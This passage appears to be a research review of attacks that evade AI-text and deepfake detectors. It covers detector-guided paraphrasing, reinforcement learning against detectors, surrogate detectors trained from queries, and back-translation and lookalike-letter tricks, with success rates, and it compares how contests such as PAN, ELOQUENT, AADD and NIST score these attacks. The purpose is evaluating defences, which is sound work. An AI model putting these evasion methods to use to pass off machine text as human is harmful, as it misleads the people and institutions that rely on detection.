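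Most studies publish an attack's overall success rate on each detector instead of its transfer rate. The transfer rate nearly equals the success rate on the new detector if the attack almost always evades the source detector, the one it was tuned to. In general, the transfer rate can't exceed the success rate on the new detector divided by the success rate on the source. An attack that evades the source 98% of the time and another detector 3% of the time has a transfer rate of at most 3.1%.

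### Text rewritten with one detector as a guide

By 2024, Shi and colleagues had used language models to find word substitutions and prompts that fooled detectors. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (2024) found that training a model to evade one detector also helped it evade others. Newer studies test whether this holds for a wider range of detectors.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model paraphrase AI-written texts while a guide detector's scores steered its choice of words. The attacker needs the guide's scores but no access to the other detectors. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, with RoBERTa-Large as the guide detector.

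| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report that detection rates fell by 87.9% on average relative to the unaltered texts. That average includes the detector used to guide the attack, and without it the fall is about 86%. The attack clearly transfers, but five of the eight detectors caught less than a third of the unaltered texts, so most of those texts already evaded them. MAGE, a detector trained on text from many sources, is a better test, and its detection rate fell from 77% to 14%.

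RADAR is a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing. The guided attack cut its detection rate by nearly two thirds, but its AUC stayed at 0.77, so it ranked the texts no worse overall than before.

The watermark results have a different explanation, because any thorough rewriting disturbs the hidden pattern of word choices. Plain paraphrasing alone cut detection of the KGW watermark from 100% to 29.5%, so the guide accounts for only a small part of the effect.

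Cheng and colleagues set no minimum for quality, but they asked GPT-4o to rate the rewrites from 1 to 5. Plain paraphrases averaged 4.75 and guided ones 4.48, so the attack seems to have reduced readability only slightly.

### Training against one detector or two

A model can also learn to evade detectors through reinforcement learning, in which it produces many rewrites and training makes it more likely to produce ones like those that earned high rewards. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) rewarded a model for low scores on two detectors, RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT. They compared it with AuthorMist, an earlier model trained against a single detector. Once trained, both models write one paraphrase per text without querying any detector. The test used 14,656 AI-written texts, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

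| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | AuthorMist | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 20.3% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 8.9% |

Ranganath and Ramesh used Binoculars to help choose the final version of StealthRL, so MAGE is the only detector that played no part in its development. StealthRL did far better against MAGE than AuthorMist, which was only slightly better than plain paraphrasing. This suggests but doesn't establish that training against two detectors produces a more general attack.

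But StealthRL also changed the meaning much more. On an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, it scored 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for AuthorMist and 0.97 for plain paraphrasing. Its reward weighted evasion ten times as heavily as similarity in meaning. StealthRL and AuthorMist also differ in other ways. Ranganath and Ramesh describe AuthorMist as trained against RoBERTa, though the name of the version they used, authormist-originality, suggests a commercial detector. A fair comparison would require training the same model once against one detector and once against two, with the same limit on changes in meaning.

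The same study included a weaker version of guided paraphrasing, which wrote four complete paraphrases and kept the one that RoBERTa-Large scored lowest. It preserved the meaning almost as well as plain paraphrasing, but MAGE still caught 66.6% of the results. RoBERTa-Large has much less influence on the text when its scores are used only to choose among four finished drafts than when they guide each word, so attacks may transfer better when they are optimised harder against one detector, at least up to a point.

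### Learning from the target's answers

Attackers who can query a detector can tune an attack to it instead of hoping that one tuned to another detector will work. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small rewriting model against detectors built on three older language models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT. An attacker with full access to the detector can calculate how each change to a text would affect its score. If the attacker can only query the detector, they submit texts, train a copy of the detector on its verdicts and attack the copy. After 2,000 queries, this was about 90% as effective as having full access.

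Meng and colleagues used ROUGE, a score that is 1 for identical texts, to measure how much of the original wording survived. In the query tests, they kept the score between 0.85 and 0.9, a much tighter limit than in the paraphrasing studies. They trained copies of two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, on the detectors' answers and used the copies to produce the rewrites. On two collections of texts, the rewrites evaded Sapling 45% and 58% of the time, and Scribbr 79% and 66% of the time. Both detectors had missed less than 3% of the unaltered texts. The queries to Sapling cost about $10 per collection. Scribbr has since switched to stronger detectors.

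These figures measure how well an attack on a copy works on the original, which is easier than attacking a detector that nobody can query. Meng and colleagues also tested copies trained on different data from the target, and evasion usually became easier. For AI-written news, the evasion rate was close to 100% on three different detectors. They point out that detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so some of these texts would probably have escaped detection without an attack.

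They also averaged the scores of several detectors that used different language models but the same training data. On a collection of questions and answers, averaging three detectors only halved the evasion rate. An attacker who beats all three may therefore have found a weakness that comes from their shared training data and that a detector trained on different data might not have.

### A text contest with only unseen detectors

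ELOQUENT's attackers can't query the PAN detectors they are trying to evade. To practise for the 2026 edition, Tommasel and Rodriguez (*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, 2026) built their own version of mdok, one of the best detectors from PAN 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write texts that this detector would classify as human-written.

The team tested the trained model on 66 writing tasks. Before training, the model had evaded the practice detector on one of them. After training, it did so on 39 at the first attempt, and on 65 (98.5%) when the program could write up to ten versions and stop at one that scored low enough. This entry finished sixth in the contest. The team's second entry, which had evaded the practice detector on only 80% of the tasks, finished seventh.

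The ranks can't be converted into transfer rates, because they depend on how good the other entries were. Still, a method that beat its practice detector almost every time ended up in the middle of the ranking. Training had shortened the texts from an average of 551 words to 374, narrowed their vocabulary and made them repeat more phrases, which may explain the result. The reward discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, but included no check on meaning or quality. Tommasel and Rodriguez think the model may have learned patterns that exploit their practice detector in particular.

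### AADD-2025

The Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors challenge of 2025 (AADD-2025) gives the most detailed evidence from a contest on whether attacks transfer between detectors. The organisers, from IPLAB at the University of Catania, gave participants 1,403 AI-generated images to alter so that four detectors would classify them as real. Participants received two of the detectors, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The organisers withheld ViT-B/16, a different type of detector, and a second DenseNet that analyses an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. They published the ranking only after all 13 teams had submitted, so nobody could use it to learn about the hidden detectors.

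For each detector that an altered image fooled, the team earned the image's SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original that is 1 for identical images:

score = sum of SSIM over all pairs of an image and a detector it fools

The maximum score was 5,612 points (4 × 1,403), half of them from the visible detectors. The second- and third-place teams, Safe AI and RoMa, published their success rates on each detector.

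| | Safe AI (second) | RoMa (third) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (visible) | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121 (visible) | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (hidden) | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 on frequencies (hidden) | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Average SSIM | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Final score | 2,709 | 2,679 |

Nearly every image fooled the visible detectors, so the transfer rates to the hidden ones can't have been much higher than the success rates in the table. According to *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025), RoMa would have had 2,589 points from the visible detectors alone. The two hidden ones added only 90.

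Both teams had prepared for hidden detectors. RoMa trained two extra detectors to practise on, one of them a ViT-B/16, and Safe AI added a ready-made ViT-B/16. The organisers also used a ViT-B/16, but practising on the same type of detector didn't help much. Göller and colleagues suspect that the organisers' version was trained on different photographs. Safe AI's version recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes, while the organisers' recognised nearly all of them. The Safe AI team (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) later found in *MIG-COW* that leaving out their ViT-B/16 would have raised their average success on the hidden detectors from 5.6% to 7.2% and their score to 2,747, seven points more than the winner's.

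The winning team, MR-CAS, probably did much better than the other top teams on the hidden detectors, because it seems to have won with the lowest image similarity (SSIM). The organisers' summary, *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025), gives the top three teams' SSIM as 0.74 to 0.93. Safe AI and RoMa were both above 0.9, so the 0.74 should belong to MR-CAS. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks developed against ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 every time, but this is weaker evidence because teams could practise on both.

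If the winner's average similarity was 0.74, it earned at most 2,076 points from the visible detectors (2 × 1,403 × 0.74), so at least 664 of its 2,740 points came from the hidden ones. A success earns at most one point, so the winner fooled the hidden detectors in at least 24% of 2,806 attempts, or about 32% if the successful images had average similarity. This fits the organisers' statement that the winning attack transferred even to vision transformers, the type that includes ViT-B/16. They say the same of Safe AI's attack, but Safe AI's own figure of 1.5% contradicts this.

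The formula therefore gave two very different attacks scores only 61 points, or about 2%, apart. RoMa's changes were hard to see but rarely fooled a hidden detector. The winner's changes were more noticeable but apparently fooled the hidden detectors several times as often.

RoMa's images show why a team might not pursue transfer. The team used weak noise on the low-resolution images and stronger noise on the high-resolution ones, hoping that the stronger noise would transfer. The success rate on the hidden detectors was higher with the stronger noise (5.3% versus 1.8%), but average similarity (SSIM) was lower (0.869 versus 0.997), which also reduces the points from the visible detectors. If weak noise would have preserved the high-resolution images as well as it did the low-resolution ones, the stronger noise needed a success rate of about 17% on the hidden detectors to match the weak noise's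 score.

### What different contest designs reward

A contest with one visible detector gives participants no reason to find attacks that also work on other detectors. They will use any flaw that works, including one that no other detector has. This format suits a company that wants to find and repair flaws in its own product, but it is a poor way to find attacks that threaten detectors in general. In such a contest, Tommasel and Rodriguez's 98.5% would have looked almost perfect.

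Averaging over several visible detectors rewards attacks that work on all of them, but it also rewards teams that beat some detectors and ignore the rest. RoMa's average success rate over the four detectors in AADD-2025 was 51%. An attack that fooled each of them about half the time would have had about the same average, and would probably fool a fifth detector more often. Organisers could count an image only if it fools at least three of the four. Under that rule, at most 99 of RoMa's 1,403 images would have counted, because each would have had to fool at least one of the two hidden detectors, and only 45 fooled one and 54 the other.

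Organisers can also hold back some detectors for the final ranking, and the result then depends on how much weight those detectors carry. When Seo and colleagues compared several methods on the AADD-2025 images, an older method, MI-FGSM, fooled the hidden detectors 7.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the team's own entry. But it fooled the visible detectors only about 90% of the time and scored 2,480, which would have put it in seventh place. If only the hidden detectors had counted, MI-FGSM would have ranked above the team's entry, since the two methods preserved the images equally well.

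A hidden detector is also much less useful after the contest. Seo and colleagues reran their attacks after the organisers released the official evaluation code, and *ARMOR++* (2026) uses the AADD-2025 images as a benchmark for new attacks. Researchers can now tune their methods to detectors that were once secret, so organisers need new detectors for each edition.

The 2026 edition put more weight on transfer. IPLAB's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* describes eight trained detectors, of which participants received two. Each team could submit one set of 1,600 altered images, and the organisers compressed the images before scoring them, much as a social media site would. The top two teams scored 5,562 and 4,726, while the other eight teams scored between 1,652 and 2,846.

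If a success earned at most one point, as in 2025, the two visible detectors could have contributed no more than 3,200 points. The winner must then have fooled hidden detectors at least 2,362 times. IPLAB does not make clear whether all eight detectors counted or only six, but even with six hidden detectors, the winner succeeded in about 25% of the attempts against them. The eight lower-ranked teams could have earned their scores without fooling any hidden detector. Safe AI, which placed second in 2025, came eighth.

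Hiding some detectors changed what teams tried, but this evidence doesn't establish that it produces more general attacks. RoMa and Safe AI both added practice detectors because of the hidden ones, yet their attacks still transferred badly. The best entries of 2026 may have transferred well because more detectors were hidden, or because of the compression, the new images or the skill of two teams. Nobody seems to have run the same contest with and without hidden detectors. A fair test would randomly assign teams to one version or the other, then try all their attacks on other detectors that neither group had seen and that didn't count towards either ranking.

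## Contests in which the detector is updated

Most of the contests described so far tested attacks on fixed detectors. In everyday use, companies retrain their detectors as people find new ways to evade them. Some contests imitate this by running in several rounds, with time in between for builders to improve their detectors and for attackers to respond.

The evidence on contests in which the detector is updated comes mainly from NIST's text evaluations and from PAN and ELOQUENT. Nobody seems to have run the same contest with and without updates, so it is hard to separate the effect of updating from other changes between rounds. Research on other language tasks and some theoretical work fill part of this gap.

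### One update cycle and its possible outcomes

A typical cycle goes like this:

1. Attackers submit texts designed to get past version 1 of a detector.
2. The builders label those texts as AI-made and add them to the training data, along with more human writing.
3. They retrain the detector and choose a threshold using human texts that they kept out of the training.
4. They freeze the result as version 2 and the next round opens.
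5. Attackers find that some of their methods no longer work, and adapt.

Builders can also lower the threshold instead of retraining the detector. This raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, but the detector ranks texts no better than before. Detection rates before and after an update are therefore comparable only at the same false positive rate.

Suppose the attackers in round 1 translated AI-written essays into Hindi and back. A detector retrained on those essays might learn general signs that a machine has reworded a text, which would help against other kinds of rewriting too. Or it might learn only a few phrases that the translation program overuses, and so catch the old essays but miss the next method. If the builders train only on the newest attacks, the detector may also lose what it learned earlier, and the contest can cycle as attackers go back to an old method.

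The following invented detection rates show how to tell these outcomes apart. Attackers developed the round 1 attacks against version 1, the round 2 attacks against version 2, and so on. All versions have a false positive rate of 1%.

| Outcome | Detector | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Version 1 | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| | Version 2 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
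| | Version 3 | 92% | 90% | 75% |
| Patching | Version 1 | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| | Version 2 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| | Version 3 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Cycling | Version 1 | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| | Version 2 | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| | Version 3 | 40% | 90% | 40% |

In all three cases, each new version catches 90% of the previous round's attacks, so an organiser who reports only that figure will always seem to have solved the problem. Testing each version on the attacks made against it is more informative. The detection rate then rises from 40% to 60% and 75% if the detector has generally improved, but stays at 40% if the builders are patching or cycling. Distinguishing patching from cycling requires running version 3 on the round 1 attacks. It catches 90% of them after patching and 40% after cycling.

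Even the full table can mislead if the attackers change. The rise from 40% to 75% could also happen because the best attackers left after the first round. Organisers can check for this by testing every version of the detector on a set of attacks that nobody uses for training.

Updates turn into patches partly because the easiest clues to learn are often specific to one AI model. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a detector for another PAN task, on AI-written reasoning, that used clues tied to particular models. These clues separated human and AI texts well in the training data, but none of them appeared in texts from a different domain. Measures of vocabulary and of how well a text compresses still worked on every text. The team therefore built its entry for the main detection task from 44 features that apply to any genre, accepting that they fit the training data less closely.

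### NIST's 2024 pilot

NIST launched its first contest between text generators and detectors in April 2024, as described in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025). Generator teams received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to produce a summary of at most 250 words that detectors would classify as human-written. Detector teams received human-written and AI-generated summaries, without the articles, and gave each a score between 0 and 1.

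The generators had two rounds and the detectors had three. NIST made all the AI summaries in the first detector round, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Summaries from the first generator round went into the second detector round, and those from the second generator round went into the third.

| | Detector round 1 | Detector round 2 | Detector round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
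| Detector submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |
| AI-made summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |

There were 172 registrations from 13 countries, but only 14 organisations took part. Six outside teams took part in the first generator round and three in the second. Four teams entered both as generators and as detectors, and NIST left out each one's detection results on its own summaries.

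Some generators evaded most of the detectors, and some detectors caught the output of almost every generator. Iyer and colleagues compared the AUCs of all submissions in each round and found that high scores became more common from round 1 to round 2 and again in round 3. They take this as a sign that the detectors generally improved, but note that the test sets were different.

### Did the detectors improve?

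Average scores could also have risen because the weakest teams left, but there is no clear sign that mainly weak teams did. Of the teams that left, one had an entry with an AUC of 0.985 on NIST's GPT-4 summaries in round 1, and another had entries between 0.979 and 0.987. A third had an entry at 0.478, slightly worse than chance.

The way Iyer and colleagues pooled the scores is a bigger problem. They gave every submission equal weight, so a team that made 92 of the 161 submissions in round 3 had 92 times the weight of a team that entered once. The three most active teams in round 3 made 46% of all submissions in round 1, 92% in round 2 and 93% in round 3. The pooled scores could therefore rise just because these teams submitted many versions of a detector that already worked.

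Teams uploaded their detectors' scores for each summary instead of the detectors, so they had access to the test texts. They also got frequent feedback, because NIST's public leaderboard updated automatically whenever the system scored a submission. Teams could therefore overfit to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

Round 3 also reused the 270 summaries that outside generators had written for round 2, and these made up 18% of round 3's AI-written summaries. Even if familiarity had raised the AUC on those summaries from 0.80 to 1, the overall AUC would have risen by only 0.036.

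The overlap was probably larger, though. Both rounds used four human summaries per topic, and round 3 included all 25 topics from round 2, so it very likely reused that round's 100 human summaries. NIST may also have reused its own 160 AI-made summaries. If so, about two thirds of the pairs in round 3 contained at least one text that teams had already seen. Teams never received the correct labels, which limited how much they could learn from the repetition.

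Some old texts still evaded detection in round 3. Iyer and colleagues list 27 cases from that round in which a detector did no better than chance on a generator's summaries and scored them as almost certainly human. In 20 of the 27, the summaries dated from the first generator round, so teams had already encountered them in round 2 but had not fixed their detectors to catch them.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from a team that made one submission per round. Its AUC on NIST's GPT-4 summaries rose from 0.938 in round 1 to 0.997 in round 3. Its scores also became better calibrated, and their average squared error on human summaries fell from 0.074 to 0.006. Repeated tries within a round can't explain the improvement, and the AI model was the same in both rounds. The summaries covered 10 topics in round 1 and 45 in round 3, so some of the gain may come from the change of topics.

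NIST's reading is plausible for at least some teams, but the pooled AUCs don't establish it for the group. NIST could test it further without another contest, because twenty of the topics in round 3 had not appeared in any earlier detector round. If the remaining teams did equally well on new and old topics, familiarity with the test set would be an unlikely explanation. Giving each team the same weight would also help.

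None of this would fill in the table of detector versions against rounds. NIST collected scores, not software, so it can't run a round 1 detector on the attacks from round 3. It also didn't run the same detector of its own in all three detector rounds, which would have shown whether the texts had become harder for detectors.

Only three generator teams remained in round 3, and one of them made 17 of the roughly 20 new generator submissions. A detector that recognised that team's style would therefore have done well on most of the new texts.

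### NIST's 2026 edition

NIST changed the design considerably for its second text contest, which *NIST's GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* originally dated to 2025. A revised plan from NIST (2026) describes three roles:

- Generators build systems that write text.
- Prompters write the instructions for those systems. One set of prompts has to produce accurate text, the other text that is misleading but believable.
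- Discriminators, NIST's word for detectors, estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text and what share of the public would believe its main message.

Adding prompters makes it possible to tell whether a text evades detection because of the generator or because of the prompt. If five prompters use the same generator and only one gets past the detectors, the evasion is mostly due to the prompt. Each generator team must also register with a prompter team and submit prompts of its own.

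The plan also solves the problem of the missing software. Teams submit generators and discriminators as self-contained programs, which NIST runs on its own servers with test data that participants never see. The programs must give the same output for the same input wherever possible. NIST could therefore run a detector from the first of the two planned phases on texts from the second, although it does not promise in the plan to do so.

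NIST also changed its definition of a successful attack. In the pilot, generators could succeed by pushing a detector's AUC to 0.5 or below. Under the new plan, the best result is an AUC close to 0.5, and NIST describes much lower values as "over-deception". In an extreme example from the pilot, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.0083 on ten summaries from a generator, meaning that it scored an AI-made summary above a human one in about 15 of 1,800 pairs. The detector had separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.99.

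The change matters most in a contest with updates. A text that looks "more human than human" may fool the current detector completely and still be easy to catch after retraining. An attack that reduces the detector to chance gives its builders less to use in retraining. Participants may be unsure which goal to pursue, however, because NIST's *GenAI* contest page still listed any AUC of 0.5 or below as a success for generators after the plan had changed.

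The second phase was originally scheduled to end on October 30, 2026. The revised schedule on the contest page moved the practice run to September and October and gave no dates for either main phase. In late October, NIST listed the contest as ongoing but said that practice submissions "will be available soon". So the 2026 edition has no results yet, and whether enough teams will stay for both phases is not yet known.

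### PAN and ELOQUENT from 2024 to 2026

PAN and ELOQUENT run the same cycle more slowly. Each round takes a year, and each side can study the published results before the next one.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report that 35 teams registered to write texts for the 2024 contest, but only three submitted any, and none of their entries reduced the detectors' performance. The organisers made detection harder with simple changes of their own, such as cutting texts to 35 words or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

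The attackers did much better in 2025, although only five of the 49 registered teams took part. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, give the share of AI-made texts that each attack got past the detectors, averaged over all the detectors in the contest. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Missed by the detectors |
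|---|---|
| Translation from English to Hindi and back, second version | 62.5% |
| Translation to another language and back, using a smaller model | 60.9% |
| Replacing letters with lookalikes | 42.8% |
| Translation from English to Hindi and back, first version | 27.6% |
| Telling the model to write as a particular persona | 8.1% |

The attackers may have learned from their defeat, and the organisers credit more directed experiments. But the detectors' task had also become harder, because they no longer had a human text to compare with the AI-made one. Each attack also consisted of only 22 texts. The two versions of the Hindi attack had very different results, which suggests that details matter a great deal or that results on so few texts are unstable.

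The detectors' scores are also hard to compare between years. The winner's overall score rose from 0.924 in 2024 to 0.989 in 2025, even though the task was harder. However, the organisers subtracted half a standard deviation from the 2024 scores to penalise inconsistent detectors, and the two editions used different test texts.

A simple detector is a better measure of progress. In 2024, the third-placed team used a basic statistical classifier that relied mainly on the 1,000 most useful words. The organisers adopted a very similar classifier as a baseline in 2025 and trained it on that year's data. Only seven of the 24 teams clearly beat it, so most had not found anything better than a method from the previous year with newer training data.

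The exception was the 2025 winner, a detector by Dominik Macko, which did well on every part of the test, including the ELOQUENT texts. Macko chose the final version by testing candidates on 2,000 texts from 18 other collections in seven languages, which favours a detector that works outside the contest. Macko had also put lookalike letters into some of the training texts, which on its own could have been a patch for a known attack. Only one of the organisers' disguises affected the detector. It missed 42% of the texts paraphrased by a program called DIPPER, though the program had often produced gibberish.

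Other leading detectors seem to have generalized less well. Three evasion methods, including telling a model to write like a seven-year-old, worked better against the top ten detectors than against the full set of detectors. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that the top detectors had overfitted to the kinds of writing in their training data.

Attacks don't have to be new to work. Builders knew from the 2024 results that lookalike letters caused problems, but a year later the letters still got 43% of one team's texts past the average detector. Most builders had apparently never fixed the weakness, so this is not an example of cycling.

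*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* gives a stronger hint of cycling. It compares two kinds of detector on 6,500 texts by Claude Opus. One was a group of three detectors trained only on PAN's 2025 data. The other, Macko-pp, had apparently been trained on some of the team's own texts. Higher numbers mean the style evaded detection more successfully.

| Writing styles | Detectors trained on 2025 data | Macko-pp |
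|---|---|---|
| Imitations of W. G. Sebald or of prose from before 1923, and one other style | 0.19 or less | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| Caveman speech, stream of consciousness and imitations of Annie Dillard | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.09 or less |

No style in the test evaded both detectors. If a website switched from one to the other, attackers would have to change their style, and if it switched back, they could return to the old one. A website that ran both and flagged anything that either one flagged would catch most of these texts, but it would also have more false positives. The two kinds of detector also differ in design, so the difference in training data may not fully explain the pattern.

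For the 2026 edition, PAN had its models imitate specific human authors and said the test set would include new models and unknown methods of disguising text, but no new genres. It also required detectors to judge each text independently of the others, which rules out the self-training that some entrants used on Kaggle. *Overview of PAN 2026* describes a new watermarking task, in which participants' software adds a hidden signal to an existing text and must then find it after the organisers have altered the text in undisclosed ways.

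PAN's detector leaderboard was still empty in March 2026, before submissions were due. The workshop for the attackers' side took place in Jena in September. Individual teams' papers give some results, but they don't yet show how well the detectors as a group performed against the new attacks.

PAN could measure progress better than NIST's pilot because it stores the detectors as working software. It also included 545 texts from the unpublished 2024 test set in the 2025 test. Most of the 2024 detectors scored each text in a pair separately before comparing them, so they would need little adaptation to judge single texts. Running these and all later detectors on the 2025 attacks would produce a version of the table at the start of this section with real data.

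### Deepfake contests with two sides

Image and video contests have used a similar structure. The DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC), held in 2021 and 2022, pitted face-swap creators against detector builders. The second edition used more varied videos, a different format and new measures. These changes made the contest more realistic, but they prevent comparing the two years' scores to determine which side had improved relative to the other.

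A recent example is the deepfake task at ImageCLEF 2026. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that one team did much better against the organisers' fixed material than against other participants' work, both in making fakes and in detecting them. The team's fake images scored 0.90 for evading the organisers' detectors but 0.58 against those of other participants. Its detector was right about 99% of the organisers' basic fakes and 88% of the fakes made by other participants.

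Fakes from other participants made up 40% of a detector's score, with more realistic fakes counting more, while the organisers' basic fakes made up only 10%. A team therefore gained little by perfecting its detector on the examples it knew about. Real images from a specially selected set made up another 40%, and the team's detector classified only 57% of them correctly. A detector that labelled more images as fake in order to catch rivals' fakes would have lost points on these real images. The team thinks its detector scored lower on rivals' fakes mainly because they were generated by unfamiliar methods, and perhaps also because rivals deliberately tried to evade detection.

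### What happens over many rounds

NIST's pilot had three detector rounds and PAN has had three editions, so neither can show what happens in the long run. The longest relevant experiment, reported in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022), used a different task. People wrote statements about short passages, trying to fool a model that had to decide whether each passage supported the statement. The researchers then retrained the model on those statements and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

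The researchers also trained models on examples from people who weren't trying to fool anything. The adversarial examples were more varied in wording and grammar, and models trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a separate test written by experts. That test was not just another round of attacks, so the result is evidence that the models improved generally and not only on the kinds of errors the attacks had exposed. Earlier studies with one to three rounds had often fixed particular errors without improving performance elsewhere.

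This is encouraging for detectors, but AI writing changes with every new model, so a detector can become less accurate even if nobody attacks it. The experiment's task was more stable, because whether a passage supports a statement doesn't depend on who is writing or on the year. The experiment also used a small set of passages, which makes it easier to cover most of what can go wrong. The writers had no rivals and no reason to save a good example for later.

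Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2023) are less optimistic in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their basic setup, each round collects examples that the current model gets wrong, and the builders then fit a new model to all the examples collected so far. They prove that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. This may be because each round concentrates on the latest mistakes, so correcting them can bring back mistakes that an earlier version avoided. Wrong labels make the problem worse.

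They also study a more complicated design in which builders combine models from several sequences of data collection and then look for examples that fool the combination. This design guarantees more progress but needs far more work. The UTS results give a rough idea of why combining detectors might help, since each kind of detector caught what the other missed.

The theorem describes what can happen in the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 20-round experiment. It also assumes that the examples come from a fixed population, whereas attackers can invent new kinds of text. The result about wrong labels applies less to texts that a model wrote from start to finish, because organisers know the right label for certain. But people may disagree about how to label an AI draft if a person has edited half of it, and training on such texts could stall progress sooner.

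### Scores from different dates

Updating a detector during a contest also makes the leaderboard harder to interpret. Suppose Ana's attack gets 60% of her texts past version 1 on Monday. The organisers update the detector on Wednesday, and Ben's attack gets 50% past version 2 on Friday. Ana is ahead on the leaderboard, but Ben may have the better attack, because version 2 may be harder to evade.

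Running both attacks on version 2 could be unfair to Ana, because the organisers may have trained it on her texts. If only 15% of them still get through, she loses 45 points for being early and helping to improve the detector. Running both on version 1 avoids this but doesn't reward Ben for beating a harder target. The best option is probably to freeze the detector within each round, rank attackers separately by round and publish the version number with every score. Organisers can keep version 1 as a reference and test all attacks on it after the contest, when nobody can use the results to tune an entry.

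Leaderboards that run continuously have the same difficulty. The monthly humanizer leaderboard relies on commercial detectors, which their vendors can update at any time. A humanizer's score can therefore drop from one month to the next even if the tool hasn't changed. ELOQUENT's 2025 organisers were considering a task that stays open all year to counter the heavy loss of teams, and such a task would face this problem too.

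### When attackers save their best methods

An attacker who knows that the organisers will retrain the detector also has to decide when to reveal an attack. Suppose each essay that gets past the detector earns one point, and a strong attack gets 60 of 100 essays past the current detector while a weaker one gets 20. The organisers retrain on everything they receive in round 1, after which the strong attack would get only 10 through.

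| Choice | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strong attack immediately | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Use the weaker attack first and save the strong one | 20 | 60 | 80 |

With these invented numbers, the attacker scores more by saving the strong attack for later. The advantage is larger if only the last round counts, because saving the attack then earns 60 points and using it immediately earns 10. If points from round 1 count double, the attacker gets 130 for using it immediately and 100 for saving it.

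Waiting is also risky, because a rival may submit the same attack in the meantime. The saved attack is then worth only 10 points in round 2. If the chance of this is p, the expected total from waiting is 80 − 50p, which is better than 70 only if p is below 20%. Attackers will therefore tend to use well-known methods early and save unusual ones, which are often the ones organisers most want to see.

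Attackers who save their best methods for the last round distort the contest's results. In round 1, the detector looks stronger than it is, and its builders spend their time fixing less important weaknesses. In the last round, attackers submit the saved methods all at once and detection drops, as if the updates had made the detector worse. None of the contests in this section has published evidence that attackers did this, but organizers who record only final submissions would be unlikely to notice.

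Organisers can encourage attackers to disclose methods early by giving prizes in every round, or by paying the first person to submit each new method. They could also promise to keep a random selection of methods out of the training data until the contest ends. Attackers would then lose less by revealing a method early, and the organisers would have a set of attacks that no version of the detector had been trained on.

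## How other crowd red-teaming designs reward their participants

Paying the first person to submit each new method is close to running a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each fault they report. Organisers can also set puzzles with a definite solution, run arenas that combine several kinds of prize, ask judges to assess written reports, or hire testers and tell them what to look for.

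Two of the bounties below and one journalist's test concern AI detectors. The rest of the evidence comes from attacks on other software, mostly chatbots and AI agents (models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser). That evidence is a fair guide to how people respond to rewards, but not to how easily they would evade a detector.

### Bounties

In November 2026, GPTZero offered cash for human writing that its newest detector, GPTZero 5.0, labels as AI-made. The first person to find such a passage of at least 750 words, written in 2020 or earlier, wins $1,000. The company also pays $100 for each accepted passage of at least 300 words from a published work. In both cases the detector must rate the passage at least 75% AI. Machine translations, repeated phrases and other "trick passages" don't count.

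Neither offer pays for AI-made text that the detector misses, so bounty hunters look for false positives. An evasion contest can't reveal these because its participants submit only AI-made items.

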